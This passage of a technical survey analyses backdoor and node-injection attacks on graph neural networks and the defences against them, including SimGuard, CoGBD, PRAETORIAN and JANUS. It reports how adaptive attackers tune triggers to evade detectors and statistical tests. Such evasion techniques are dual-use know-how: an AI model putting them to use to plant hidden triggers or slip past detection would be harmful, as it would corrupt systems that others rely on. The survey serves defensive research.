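The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means the sum of absolute values. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on vector length. The accounts at (10, 30) and (1, 3) are 36/44, or 0.82, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. SimGuard sorts the scores and flags the nodes above the largest gap. It then trains a classifier on the flagged and presumed clean nodes, so it can screen new nodes without repeating the whole comparison.

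During training, SimGuard found every trigger node linked to a target, for four attacks on all six graphs. At least 93% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. When pruning was used against GTA on Cora, fewer than 1% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. With SimGuard, UGBA's success on OGB-arxiv fell from 97.5% to zero, and DPGBA's on Cora fell from 96.3% to 0.9%.

On Flickr, DPGBA's success rate fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%, yet Liu and colleagues report that 99.8% of the targets returned to the prediction they had before the attack. Both results are possible because the clean model already gave most of these nodes the target label, so most of the apparent success did not come from the trigger.

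### Can the attacker make the triggers differ?

Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that penalises similarity between triggers, with a weight $\beta$ of 1, 25 or 50. On Pubmed, attack success without a defence stayed above 99% at every weight, and SimGuard still reduced it to 4% or less. Raising the weight from 1 to 50 lowered undefended success from 99.8% to 96.2% on Physics and from 98.5% to 59.4% on Cora, a small graph, where clean accuracy also fell from 81.8% to 70.7%.

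One of the figures for Cora with a weight of 25 is probably wrong. The reported success rate after SimGuard had run is 81.8%, which would suggest that the attack got past it. But in the same row of results, 94.8% of targets returned to their original prediction, and the clean model gives the target label to only about 6% of targets. Together, these two figures limit the success rate to about 11% at most.

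The results also don't include how similar the triggers remained after the penalty. If they were still nearly identical, the experiment didn't test varied triggers. The penalty also doesn't change the number of edges. An attacker who gave some triggers one edge and others three would break SimGuard's equal-edges condition, perhaps with little downside. Comparing triggers also requires several of them, so it offers less protection against an attacker who attaches a single new trigger months after training.

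### Matching the target and missing the neighbourhood

Because a trigger node's neighbours usually include other trigger nodes, Pan and colleagues split its feature homophily into three parts:

$$h = \alpha_t \, s_t + \alpha_r \, s_r + \alpha_o \, s_o$$

Here $s_t$, $s_r$ and $s_o$ are the node's average similarities to its target, trigger and other neighbours, and the weights $\alpha$ are the fractions of its neighbours that are of each kind. Suppose a trigger node has a similarity of 0.95 to its target and 0.5 to each of two other triggers. Its homophily is (0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.65. Raising its similarity to the target to 1 would increase its homophily only to 0.67.

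An attacker can close this gap by matching every neighbour instead of only the target. If a node's cosine similarity to each neighbour is at least $T$, where $T \ge 0$, its similarity to any average of them is also at least $T$. This is because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel, so their average is never longer than the average of their lengths.

Dai and colleagues define UGBA's penalty to cover the edges inside the trigger too, so it should have this effect wherever it fully succeeds. The measurements suggest that it often doesn't fully succeed. UGBA's triggers had an average homophily of 0.16 on Cora, where Dai and colleagues set the threshold $T$ at 0.5. Unless Pan and colleagues used a much lower threshold, many edges must have fallen below it.

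GFM-BA, the attack on graph foundation models, avoids the problem by using identical trigger nodes, but a comparison among triggers could expose such copies.

The next table adds the target nodes to the trigger figures given earlier. SPEAR injects no nodes, so only its targets appear.

| Nodes | Cora | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.177 | 0.83 |
| GTA triggers | −0.117 | −0.10 |
| GTA targets | 0.133 | 0.58 |
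| UGBA triggers | 0.158 | 0.80 |
| UGBA targets | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| DPGBA triggers | 0.069 | 0.09 |
| DPGBA targets | 0.142 | 0.53 |
| SPEAR targets | 0.121 | 0.09 |

On OGB-arxiv, the averages clearly separate most attacked nodes from clean ones. On Cora, UGBA's triggers average only 0.02 below clean nodes, which is less than half a shared word for two papers with 20 dictionary words each. Averages don't show how much individual nodes vary, and with a gap this small, many clean nodes could easily score lower than a typical trigger.

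### Must an effective backdoor lower homophily?

The theorem of Pan and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that it must. With $V_B$ for the backdoored nodes and $V_C$ for the clean ones, it states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim V_B}[h_v] < \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V_C}[h_v]$$

The proof assumes that injected triggers lower the target's homophily. It also assumes that clean nodes have at least the average homophily of the whole graph. Because that average includes both clean and attacked nodes, the second assumption implies that attacked nodes as a group have at most average homophily, which is nearly the result the proof is meant to establish.

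For attacks on features, the proof assumes that the direction which pushes a node towards the target class also points away from its neighbours, which is plausible for a node whose neighbours share its class. It also assumes that the attacker never adds a second change to compensate, although an attacker who wants to pass a homophily check has good reason to add one.

Suppose a target is at (1, 0), its neighbours average (1, 0), and the second coordinate counts towards the attacker's class. The direct push is (−1, 1). Adding half of that push, (−0.5, 0.5), and a compensating (0.5, 0.5) moves the target to (1, 1), which favours the attacker's class more than before. The proof measures homophily by the inner product, the numerator of the cosine formula, and this is 1 both before and after the attack.

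The cosine, however, falls from 1 to 0.71 in this example, as the theorem predicts. Pan and colleagues report cosine in their table, but the proof covers a different quantity.

Even a correct proof that homophily drops would leave two gaps. First, it would show that the attacked nodes have lower homophily than before the attack, but the theorem compares them with other nodes. If an attacker chose targets with unusually high homophily, they could still be above the clean average after the drop. Second, the theorem sets no minimum size for the drop. In the earlier example with an unused feature, a trigger with a similarity of 0.99 could still work if the model learned a large enough weight on that feature.

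### Testing several kinds of consistency at once

SPEAR is a useful test because it defeats most checks designed for injected nodes. In each target node, it alters the features that matter most to predictions, changing about 2% of all features or at least five. On OGB-arxiv, it changes five of 128. Its success rate there was 96.6% with no defence, 98.9% after pruning and 72.6% after outlier detection. Pruning fails even though the targets' homophily is only 0.09, because the trigger is in the node's own features, as in the attack by Xing and colleagues. A defence based on finding nodes whose predictions depend on a few edges also fails, because SPEAR's trigger doesn't need edges.

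CoGBD, the defence that Pan and colleagues propose, rebuilds each node's features $x_i$ and the sum of its neighbours' features $m_i$. It then adds three errors:

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2$$

The hats mark rebuilt values, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the defender chooses. The first error is large for a node with unusual features, the second for a node with an unusual neighbourhood, and the third for a node that doesn't fit its neighbourhood. By default, the defender treats the 3% of nodes with the largest totals as suspicious. CoGBD cuts the edges of suspicious nodes that have no label. For those with a label, it trains the model to be less confident in that label.

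Across four attacks and four graphs, CoGBD left a success rate of 7.3% in the worst case and under 3% in all the others, with clean accuracy close to that of an ordinary GCN. Removing one error at a time on OGB-arxiv shows that the attacks differ in what exposes them:

| Errors used | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Without the node's own features | 0% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
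| Without the neighbourhood | 0.1% | 42.7% | 78.5% | 0.7% |
| Without the fit between them | 23.0% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 0% |

DPGBA is designed to produce ordinary features, so removing the first error makes no difference to detecting it. Detecting UGBA requires all three errors. CoGBD found 100% of UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv even though their homophily was only 0.03 below that of clean nodes, so low homophily alone is unlikely to explain the result. The large feature values that Zhang and Dai noticed are a likely reason.

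Homophily also explains little about how well CoGBD detects SPEAR on Flickr. SPEAR's target nodes had an average homophily of 0.31, against 0.32 for clean nodes, yet CoGBD found all the targets. GTA's triggers on Cora have negative homophily, but CoGBD found only a third of them. CoGBD still stopped the GTA attack because it found all the target nodes with false labels.

Some of the detection figures don't fit the default 3% cut. On Cora, that cut would flag about 69 nodes, but the reported rates for UGBA imply that CoGBD caught about 117 malicious ones. Pan and colleagues probably used a larger cut there, which would also flag more genuine nodes. They also didn't test an adaptive attack. DPGBA shows that an attacker can train against a reconstruction error, but nobody has yet shown whether an attacker can keep all three errors low without making the attack less successful.

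### Camouflage at test time

Attackers who inject nodes at test time, when the model is fixed, have the same problem. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested five general-purpose outlier detectors (COPOD, PCA, HBOS, Isolation Forest and an autoencoder) on nodes injected into OGB-Products, a graph of products that people buy together. On average, the detectors caught 98% of the nodes injected by the G-NIA attack. Adding the homophily reward of Chen and colleagues lowered this only to 91%. Once the defender removed the flagged nodes, the misclassification rate under G-NIA fell from about 99% to about 20%.

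Tao and colleagues define camouflage by comparing the distribution of small networks around injected nodes with the distribution around genuine ones. Each network consists of a node and its neighbours up to two steps away. Their framework, CANA, can be added to an existing attack and trains it against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the two groups of networks, much as DPGBA does with single triggers.

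This is a stricter standard than resembling a neighbour. If every injected node were a copy of one typical product, each would look ordinary, but the group would lack the variety of genuine nodes. The standard also works on heterophilous graphs, because it doesn't assume that neighbours are alike. In practice, how well the attack meets it is limited by how well its discriminator can tell injected nodes from genuine ones.

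Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, add a direct constraint on features. Their attacker cannot see inside the model and learns by trial and error which injected nodes cause mistakes. For each injected node $x$, JANUS collects the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of well-connected genuine nodes near the target and adds this penalty:

$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \gamma_j = 1$$

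The penalty formula in JANUS comes from optimal transport, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. As written, though, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the nearest genuine node, so it is just the squared distance to that node. Unlike cosine similarity, this distance depends on the lengths of the feature vectors. JANUS also trains a discriminator on the modified graph, to stop individually plausible nodes from forming an implausible pattern together.

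On OGB-Products, Zhang and colleagues report a detection AUROC of 0.90 for TDGIA with the homophily reward and 0.48 for JANUS, slightly worse than guessing. Both figures come from one detector, Isolation Forest, on one graph. Isolation Forest splits the data at random feature values and treats a node as suspicious if a few splits separate it from the rest. It can find outliers but doesn't check whether a node resembles its neighbours in the graph.

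JANUS also scored best on two measures of stealth, the distance to the nearest genuine node and the consistency of features between neighbours. JANUS trains on a penalty almost identical to the first measure, so its good score there is unsurprising. GNNGuard, a defence that reweights edges by similarity, is a more independent test. Against it, JANUS caused errors on 60.4% of Citeseer targets, compared with 49.6% for TDGIA with the homophily reward. On OGB-Products the figures were 93.2% and 90.9%.

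Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth makes an attack more effective. In their tests on an undefended GCN, JANUS injected one node with one edge for each Citeseer target and caused errors on 66.9% of the targets. The error rate was 58.3% without the feature penalty, 52.6% without the graph-level part, and 43.2% without either. It was 25.1% with no attack.

Because the model is fixed, an unconstrained attacker could inject the same nodes JANUS chose, so the best unconstrained attack must do at least as well. The constraint itself therefore can't explain the gain, and the unconstrained version evidently failed to find those nodes. Keeping the search close to genuine data may have helped by ruling out many useless options, and the graph-level part also gives the generator extra signals to learn from. A fairer measure of how much stealth reduces attack success would start an unconstrained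 attacker from the nodes JANUS found and let it improve them.

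## Can an effective backdoor leave no trace?

An effective backdoor will probably leave a detectable trace if its trigger consists of injected nodes and the defender runs several kinds of test. A trigger has to change predictions, and a defender can search for the nodes that change them. PRAETORIAN, a defence built on this idea, stopped almost every standard attack in its developers' tests. The theory behind it is weaker than those results. It shows that a trigger must have influence, but not that it must have more influence than genuine nodes. The attacks that hid best from PRAETORIAN were also much less successful even without the defence.

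### Why influence should show

Yang and colleagues, who developed PRAETORIAN, argue that a trigger has to outweigh the genuine evidence about its target. In the earlier fixed-model example, a user and three friends gave class A a lead of 4, so the fake accounts had to contribute more than 4 towards B. An attacker can do this with a few very influential nodes or with many nodes working together. Yang and colleagues expect very influential nodes to stand out individually, and cooperating nodes to stand out because they follow a common pattern.

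Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had already looked for this influence in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* by removing edges one at a time from a graph poisoned with DPGBA. Predictions changed far more when the removed edge led to a trigger than when it joined genuine nodes. The difference mostly disappeared when two edges joined each trigger to its target, because the remaining edge still carried the trigger's effect. Their defence, RIGBD, therefore drops many random edges at once, repeats this several times, and flags the nodes whose predictions change most.

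### Two scores for every node

PRAETORIAN's external-influence score measures how much a node affects its neighbours' predictions. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, blanks out the features of node $i$, and compares each neighbour's class probabilities before ($Y_j$) and after ($\bar{Y}_j$):

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j} \Big[\text{KL}(Y_j \,\|\, \bar{Y}_j) + \text{JS}(Y_j \,\|\, \bar{Y}_j)\Big]$$

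The sum runs over the node's $n_i$ neighbours. KL and JS are standard measures of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and both are zero when nothing changes. Suppose the poisoned model gives a user a 95% chance of being malicious, and blanking out the fake account lowers this to 5%. If the user is the fake account's only neighbour, the fake account scores about 3.1. A genuine account scores about 0.001 if blanking it out lowers the same figure only from 95% to 94%.

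The internal-correlation score measures how well the surrounding nodes predict a node's features. An autoencoder sees the graph with the features of node $i$ hidden and produces a guess $x'_i$. The score is

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x'_i)\big)^3}$$

A guess with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the true features gives a score of 8, and one with 0.9 gives 1,000. High scores therefore flag nodes that are easy to rebuild, whereas the outlier detector DOMINANT flags nodes that are hard to rebuild. If a trigger contains three identical nodes, the hidden one is easy to guess from the two visible ones, so it scores very high.

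The defender adds the two scores, giving more weight to whichever one finds more suspicious nodes on its own. It then spreads the combined scores along edges, so triggers raise the scores of their target nodes. PRAETORIAN sorts the labelled nodes by score and looks for the largest gap within the top 10%. It acts only if at least five nodes above the gap share a label. If so, it searches around those nodes for triggers, removes both the nodes and the triggers from the training data, and trains the model not to assign the suspected target label to the nodes it found.

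### What the theorem proves

Yang and colleagues support the two scores with a decomposition from game theory. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the model's output for a target when only the trigger nodes in $S$ are present. Each set of nodes receives a dividend, which is the part of its effect that smaller sets don't explain:

$$\Phi_S = \Delta(S) - \sum_{R \subsetneq S} \Phi_R$$

The dividends of single nodes add up to the external influence, EI, and those of all larger sets add up to the internal correlation, IC. EI and IC add up to the trigger's whole effect, $\Delta(T)$.

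Suppose a trigger has two nodes. Each alone raises the score for B by 1, and the pair raises it by 5. EI is then 2 and IC is 3. If an effective trigger must have a total effect of at least $\Theta$, the theorem guarantees that

$$\lVert EI \rVert \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert IC \rVert \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta$$

The theorem is sound because two parts that are both smaller than half of $\Theta$ can't add up to $\Theta$. This would hold for any way of splitting an effect in two, so the theorem's significance depends on the assumption that an effective trigger has a large effect, and on the claim that the practical scores detect it.

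### Ordinary influence can be enough

A trigger's effect only has to exceed the target's lead, which may be small. If a borderline user's lead for A is 0.8, one fake account that contributes 0.9 towards B is enough to change the prediction to B. That is less influence than a typical friend in the example has, who contributes 1 towards A.

Five fake accounts contributing 0.9 each would overturn even a lead of 4, and each would again have less influence than a friend. Their effects add, so IC is zero and EI is 4.5. The theorem still holds, but no single account needs a high external score. The internal score detects such accounts only if their features predict one another, which joint influence doesn't guarantee. In practice, attackers often reuse the same features, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared triggers with one another.

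Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which a trigger must produce a high score. For external influence, the effects of the trigger nodes must simply add, the scoring model must match the attacked model, and blanking out a node must have the same effect as removing it. Even then, the guaranteed minimum is proportional to

$$\frac{E^2}{D\,m^2}$$

where $E$ is the size of the external influence, $m$ is the number of trigger nodes and $D$ is the largest number of neighbours that the influential node may have. Going from one trigger node with one neighbour to three trigger nodes with three neighbours each divides the minimum by 27. An attacker could also lower the actual score by linking a fake account to genuine accounts that it hardly affects, because the score is an average over neighbours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating triggers from genuine nodes would also require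 a limit on how high genuine nodes can score.

They also measured how closely the practical scores follow the theoretical quantities. For 1,000 three-node triggers on Cora and Pubmed, they switched on every combination of trigger nodes and calculated the exact dividends. They compared rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.66 between the external score and the influence of single nodes, and 0.61 between the internal score, averaged over each trigger, and IC.

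These correlations are moderate, and they may overstate how well the scores rank triggers against each other. Yang and colleagues pooled triggers with genuine groups of the same size. If triggers are higher than genuine groups on both measures, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the scores can't rank the triggers themselves. Such scores may still be good enough to separate triggers from genuine nodes. The weakest correlations, 0.49 and 0.44, were for DPGBA on Cora, the attack and graph that also produced the hardest cases for PRAETORIAN.

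### Results on standard attacks

The main test covers four attacks (SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The table averages all 16 combinations.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.01% | 67.89% |
| GNNGuard | 35.05% | 66.37% |
| Outlier detection | 53.19% | 65.44% |
| RIGBD | 55.40% | 66.39% |
| Pruning | 62.33% | 65.25% |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.55% | 68.83% |

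Models trained on the graphs without an attack averaged 69.45% accuracy, and PRAETORIAN's average was 0.62 points lower. On average it found 95% of the target nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes, and more than 98% of the nodes it flagged were malicious.

The comparison puts some of the rival defenses at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied pruning and outlier detection only during training, although a defender can also use both on new nodes. That may be why GTA still succeeded 58.4% of the time against pruning on Cora, compared with 17.7% in Dai and colleagues' test, which used the same number of target nodes. RIGBD's performance also depends on the size of the attack. On Cora, UGBA succeeded against it 92.5% of the time in this test, which used ten target nodes, but only 13.2% of the time in Pan and colleagues' test, which used 40.

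Running each score alone gives better support for the two-part argument than the theorem does:

| Attack and graph | ASR, internal score only | ASR, external score only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 96.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 54.4% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 3.7% | 88.1% | 2.2% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.02% | 92.7% | 0% |

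In all 16 combinations, at least one score alone reduced attack success to about 10% or less. The score that worked could change with the graph, as it did for UGBA, so a defender can't choose a single score in advance.

After Yang and colleagues removed the malicious nodes they detected and retrained the model normally, attacks still succeeded on 66% of targets on average. Most of the reduction in attack success came from training the model to avoid the target label on the detected nodes. On Cora, average success fell from 62.4% with removal alone to 4.7% when they did this for the target nodes, and to 0.8% when they also included the trigger nodes.

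Some triggers evidently work without any poisoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attached DPGBA triggers to nodes in Cora and classified them with a model trained on clean data. The model gave the target label to 34.7% of these nodes, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. On OGB-arxiv the figure was only 5.4%. An attack that succeeds this way leaves no trace in the training graph, although its trigger nodes can still be found at test time.

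The near-zero success rates are also partly due to the repair. An unpoisoned model gives some nodes the target label by mistake, whereas PRAETORIAN trains its model specifically not to assign that label when a trigger is present. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the model gives triggered nodes their correct labels.

### False alarms and small attacks

In five runs on each graph with no attack, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, an average of 2.2 out of 19,717 on Pubmed, and an average of 3.2 out of 169,343 on OGB-arxiv. Accuracy fell by at most 0.22 points.

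One reason is that PRAETORIAN, by default, acts only when at least five suspicious nodes share a label. But an attacker with four target nodes might escape this rule, if four are enough to plant the backdoor. Yang and colleagues never tested fewer than ten target nodes. When they raised the minimum to 11 on Cora, where each attack had ten, average attack success rose from 0.4% to 46.2%.

### What several constraints cost together

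The experiments on Cora also make it possible to estimate how much success an attacker loses by accepting several constraints at once. Each row below adds one constraint to DPGBA, with ten target nodes throughout. The loss is the drop in undefended success from the row above.

| Version of the attack | ASR, undefended | Cost of the added constraint | ASR with PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trigger nodes, false labels | 92.44% | – | 0.61% |
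| One trigger node, false labels | 74.81% | 17.6 points | 0.09% |
| One trigger node, unchanged labels | 53.74% | 21.1 points | 18.09% |
| The same, with UGBA's similarity goal | 21.57% | 32.2 points | 13.91% |

The last version must therefore look typical of the whole graph, as DPGBA requires, and resemble its target, as UGBA requires. The stealth requirements lower attack success by a total of 70.9 points.

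With PRAETORIAN running, the constraints raise the attack's success rate from 0.61% to 18.09%, but adding the similarity goal lowers it to 13.91%. The similarity goal makes the attack harder to detect, but not by enough to make up for how much it weakens the attack. PRAETORIAN found only 20% of the target nodes and 18% of the trigger nodes in the combined attack.

An attack that uses a single trigger node and leaves labels unchanged weakens both scores. There are no other trigger nodes whose features could reveal it. Its target in the training graph already belongs to the target class, so blanking out the trigger barely changes the prediction. The trigger has to change a prediction only after training, when the attacker attaches it to a node from another class. The argument that an effective trigger must have influence applies then, but PRAETORIAN measures influence in the training graph.

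The cost of each constraint depends on the others. The next table gives undefended success for different trigger sizes, again with ten target nodes.

| Trigger nodes | DPGBA, false labels | DPGBA, unchanged labels | Unchanged labels and similarity goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 53.7% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.3% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 96.2% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 97.7% | 70.5% |

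Leaving the labels unchanged lowers attack success by 21 points with one trigger node, but has no effect with three or more. The similarity goal lowers it by 27 to 32 points at every trigger size. Adding trigger nodes recovers much of the lost success but makes the attack easier to detect. With three trigger nodes, PRAETORIAN cut the combined attack's success rate from 67.7% to 0.1%.

Raising the number of target nodes from 10 to 160 had a similar effect. The combined attack's success rose from 21.6% to 49.0% without a defence, but fell from 13.9% to 0.6% against PRAETORIAN. Additional poisoned nodes make the trigger easier for the classifier to learn, but also easier for the defender to recognise.

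Under the same constraints of one trigger node and unchanged labels, UGBA still succeeded on 92.2% of targets without a defence, close to the 94.1% for its ordinary three-node version. Adding DPGBA's goal of making features typical of the graph lowered the one-node attack's success rate to the same 21.6%, a drop of 71 percentage points. The attacker therefore seems to lose most when the features must be both similar to the target's and typical of the graph. The PRAETORIAN defence reduced the success rate of the one-node attack without this goal to 6.8%.

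These estimates of how much stealth reduces attack success are rough, because UGBA and DPGBA differ in more than their stealth goals and the results come from five runs on one small graph. The figures may also reflect a poor combination of two attacks that nobody designed to work together. Zhang and Dai's attack, which combined the same two goals and used false labels, was far more successful.

### Attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN

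Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. One attacker optimised its triggers against a full copy of PRAETORIAN, but its success rate was zero once the defence was applied. It could change the triggers' features and internal edges but not the number of trigger nodes. The attack also lowered the undefended model's clean accuracy to 71.6%, which an operator could notice. Attacks that used weaker triggers in training than at test time also had no success, and attacks with several target labels succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

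Noisy insertions worked better. The attacker added random noise to the trigger features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, so that trigger nodes no longer predicted one another. Spreading the effect over many nodes also reduced each node's influence. Some of these attacks still succeeded at least 80% of the time on Cora, some with little loss of clean accuracy.

The theory described above misses this possibility, that many nodes can be effective together without being individually influential or predictable from one another. The attack is still far from invisible. The largest setting used 100 trigger nodes for each of 160 targets, which adds 16,000 fake nodes to a graph of 2,708. Yang and colleagues suggest checking for unusual numbers of connections, and a detector of unusual features should also easily pick up noise on this scale.

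### Feature-only triggers and newer attacks

The decomposition covers any change to the graph, including changes to a target's own features, but PRAETORIAN's scores are narrower. The external score measures how a node affects its neighbours, but not how it affects its own prediction. The internal score is high when the neighbours predict a node's features well, and they may not predict altered features well. SPEAR, which hides its trigger in the target's features, could therefore score low on both, but Yang and colleagues don't test it.

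RIGBD, which also relies on influence between nodes, does badly against SPEAR. Pan and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 62% of the time on Cora, 90% on Pubmed, 97% on OGB-arxiv and nearly 100% on Flickr. Dropping edges changed predictions for SPEAR's targets no more than for clean nodes. SPEAR does leave another kind of trace, which the same researchers' defence, CoGBD, detects. An attacker who controls only fake accounts can't use SPEAR, because it requires changing the features of genuine nodes.

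BA-Logic, from *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026), is a harder case because it uses injected nodes and unchanged labels. It is designed to make the model rely more on the trigger than on the target's genuine neighbours. It attaches triggers to target-class nodes that the model finds hard to classify, and it includes a similarity goal like UGBA's. On OGB-arxiv, its success rate was 96.8% after pruning and 93.2% under RIGBD. Versions of UGBA and DPGBA with unchanged labels fell below 0.2% under RIGBD.

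This result makes it harder to generalize from the reductions in attack success measured on Cora. An attack designed to work without changing labels can evidently also aim for similarity and still succeed, at least on a larger graph and when features don't have to be typical.

BA-Logic also supports the claim that an effective trigger needs influence. Zhang, Ma and Dai prove, for a simplified model, that attack success is limited when trigger nodes make up less than half of the neighbours that matter most to a prediction, and that the limit becomes stricter as that share falls. BA-Logic works by raising the trigger's importance, which PRAETORIAN's external score might detect. But Yang and colleagues did not test BA-Logic, and RIGBD, which also looks for influential triggers, misses BA-Logic's trigger.

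### Genuine patterns that work like triggers

Influence is evidence of an attack only if genuine data rarely have the same kind of influence. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto training images of cats and left the labels unchanged, which produced images that are unusual but could occur in genuine data. Adding a hat to another image then pushed the model towards "cat".

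The same can happen on a social platform. Suppose malicious users often befriend accounts that post 50 links a day. A model trained on clean data will treat having such a friend as evidence of malice. An attacker can then make an innocent user look malicious by linking them to a fake account that posts as often, without poisoning the training data. The fake account has the same influence as the genuine accounts it imitates, so a defence that removed this influence would also discard useful evidence.

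Khaddaj and colleagues respond by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, the one whose effect grows most when the model sees another example of it. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to flag the weaker one first. PRAETORIAN relies on a similar assumption about influential nodes. Its low false-alarm rate suggests that the assumption holds on the four graphs tested. On Cora and Pubmed, it flagged none of the 100 best-connected nodes, which are likely candidates for high influence. A graph with stronger natural patterns could give a different result.

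Some backdoors are provably undetectable when the attacker edits a model's weights instead of its data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) show that, for certain networks, no efficient test can reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to every weight.

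## How should detectability be measured?

A measurement of how much attack success is lost by hiding injected nodes is only as informative as the test the attacker had to pass. The usual tests compare statistics of the whole graph before and after an attack, and attackers can pass them with very little loss of success. A detector that examines the poisoned graph itself is a more realistic test, but its results can depend heavily on details such as whether it keeps running after training.

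### Comparing the graph before and after

Researchers usually compare the original and attacked graphs on one of three node properties: degree (the number of edges a node has), clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other), or feature homophily. They calculate the property for every node in each graph and test whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution.

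The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \big| F_{\text{before}}(x) - F_{\text{after}}(x) \big|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of nodes with a value of $x$ or less. Suppose a small platform has ten accounts and an attacker adds two friendships:

| Change | Friends per account | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | – |
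| Each one-friend account befriends a two-friend account | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.2 |
| The most popular account befriends the next two | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 0.1 |

The second attack adds as many friendships as the first but halves $D$. The test measures how many accounts exceed a given number of friends, not by how much they exceed it.

The likelihood-ratio test fits a statistical model to the original graph's degrees, then calculates how likely the attacked graph's degrees are under that model. A low likelihood counts as evidence of tampering.

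Both tests can miss large changes to a large graph. Cora has 2,708 papers, so by the standard formula $D$ must reach about 0.037 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires the degrees of about 100 papers to cross the same value. An attacker could pick 26 papers and link each one to 20 others in the group. This would add 260 edges, nearly 5% of the graph's total, but $D$ would be at most 0.01.

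A typical backdoor on Cora is smaller still. Ten three-node triggers add 30 nodes and change the degrees of ten targets, so $D$ can't exceed about 0.015. The homophily test has the same weakness, because fewer than 100 nodes would normally change, even counting the targets' existing neighbours, whose homophily shifts slightly. GTA's triggers would therefore pass both tests, although their negative homophily makes them easy to prune.

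### How cheaply attackers pass these tests

Jo and colleagues measured this weakness on Cora with KS tests on degree, clustering and homophily, and with the likelihood-ratio test on degree. Their attack adds edges between existing nodes, increasing the number of edges by 4% to 20%. To make it adaptive, they generate four times as many candidate edges as they need, without regard to detectability. They then repeatedly add the candidate that keeps the test's score lowest.

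This lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy, and it became stronger when the attacker was evading the clustering test or the likelihood-ratio test. As with JANUS, the unconstrained version must have missed some better options.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues tested how many edges must be added before each test begins to respond. The adaptive attacker's scores stayed near zero until the added edges reached 5% to 12% of the original number of edges, depending on the test. No test gave a statistically significant result below 10%, which on Cora is more than 500 false edges.

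### A measure that forces a trade-off

Jo and colleagues conclude that a good measure should force an adaptive attacker to choose between staying noticeable and doing less damage. They call a measure bypassable if the attacker can avoid both. Separately, they want a measure to react to small attacks. If an attacker can lower a score from 0.9 to 0.4 without doing less damage, the measure is bypassable, but 0.4 may still be high enough to raise an alarm.

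Their own measure, HideNSeek, builds on LEO, the learned edge scorer described earlier. LEO scores every edge in the attacked graph, and HideNSeek is the AUROC of those scores for separating false edges from genuine ones. AUROC compares pairs of edges, so it doesn't shrink just because there are few false edges.

To compare measures, they generate false edges equal to 10% of the original number and add them one at a time. They do this once in random order and once in the order that keeps the measure's score lowest. Each order traces a curve of noticeability against the model's accuracy, and the areas under the curves give the bypassable rate:

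$$\text{bypassable rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{area under the adaptive curve}}{\text{area under the random-order curve}}$$

If the areas are 0.12 and 0.30, the rate is 60%, which roughly means that the adaptive attacker does the same damage with a score 60% lower.

The two curves tended to be closest together for HideNSeek. Its bypassable rate was about 28% to 85% lower than that of the next-best measure, depending on the graph. The gap was largest on LastFM Asia, where the next-best measure was the KS test on degree. When the number of false edges was only 2% of the number of original edges, HideNSeek usually gave a substantial score, while the older measures stayed near zero.

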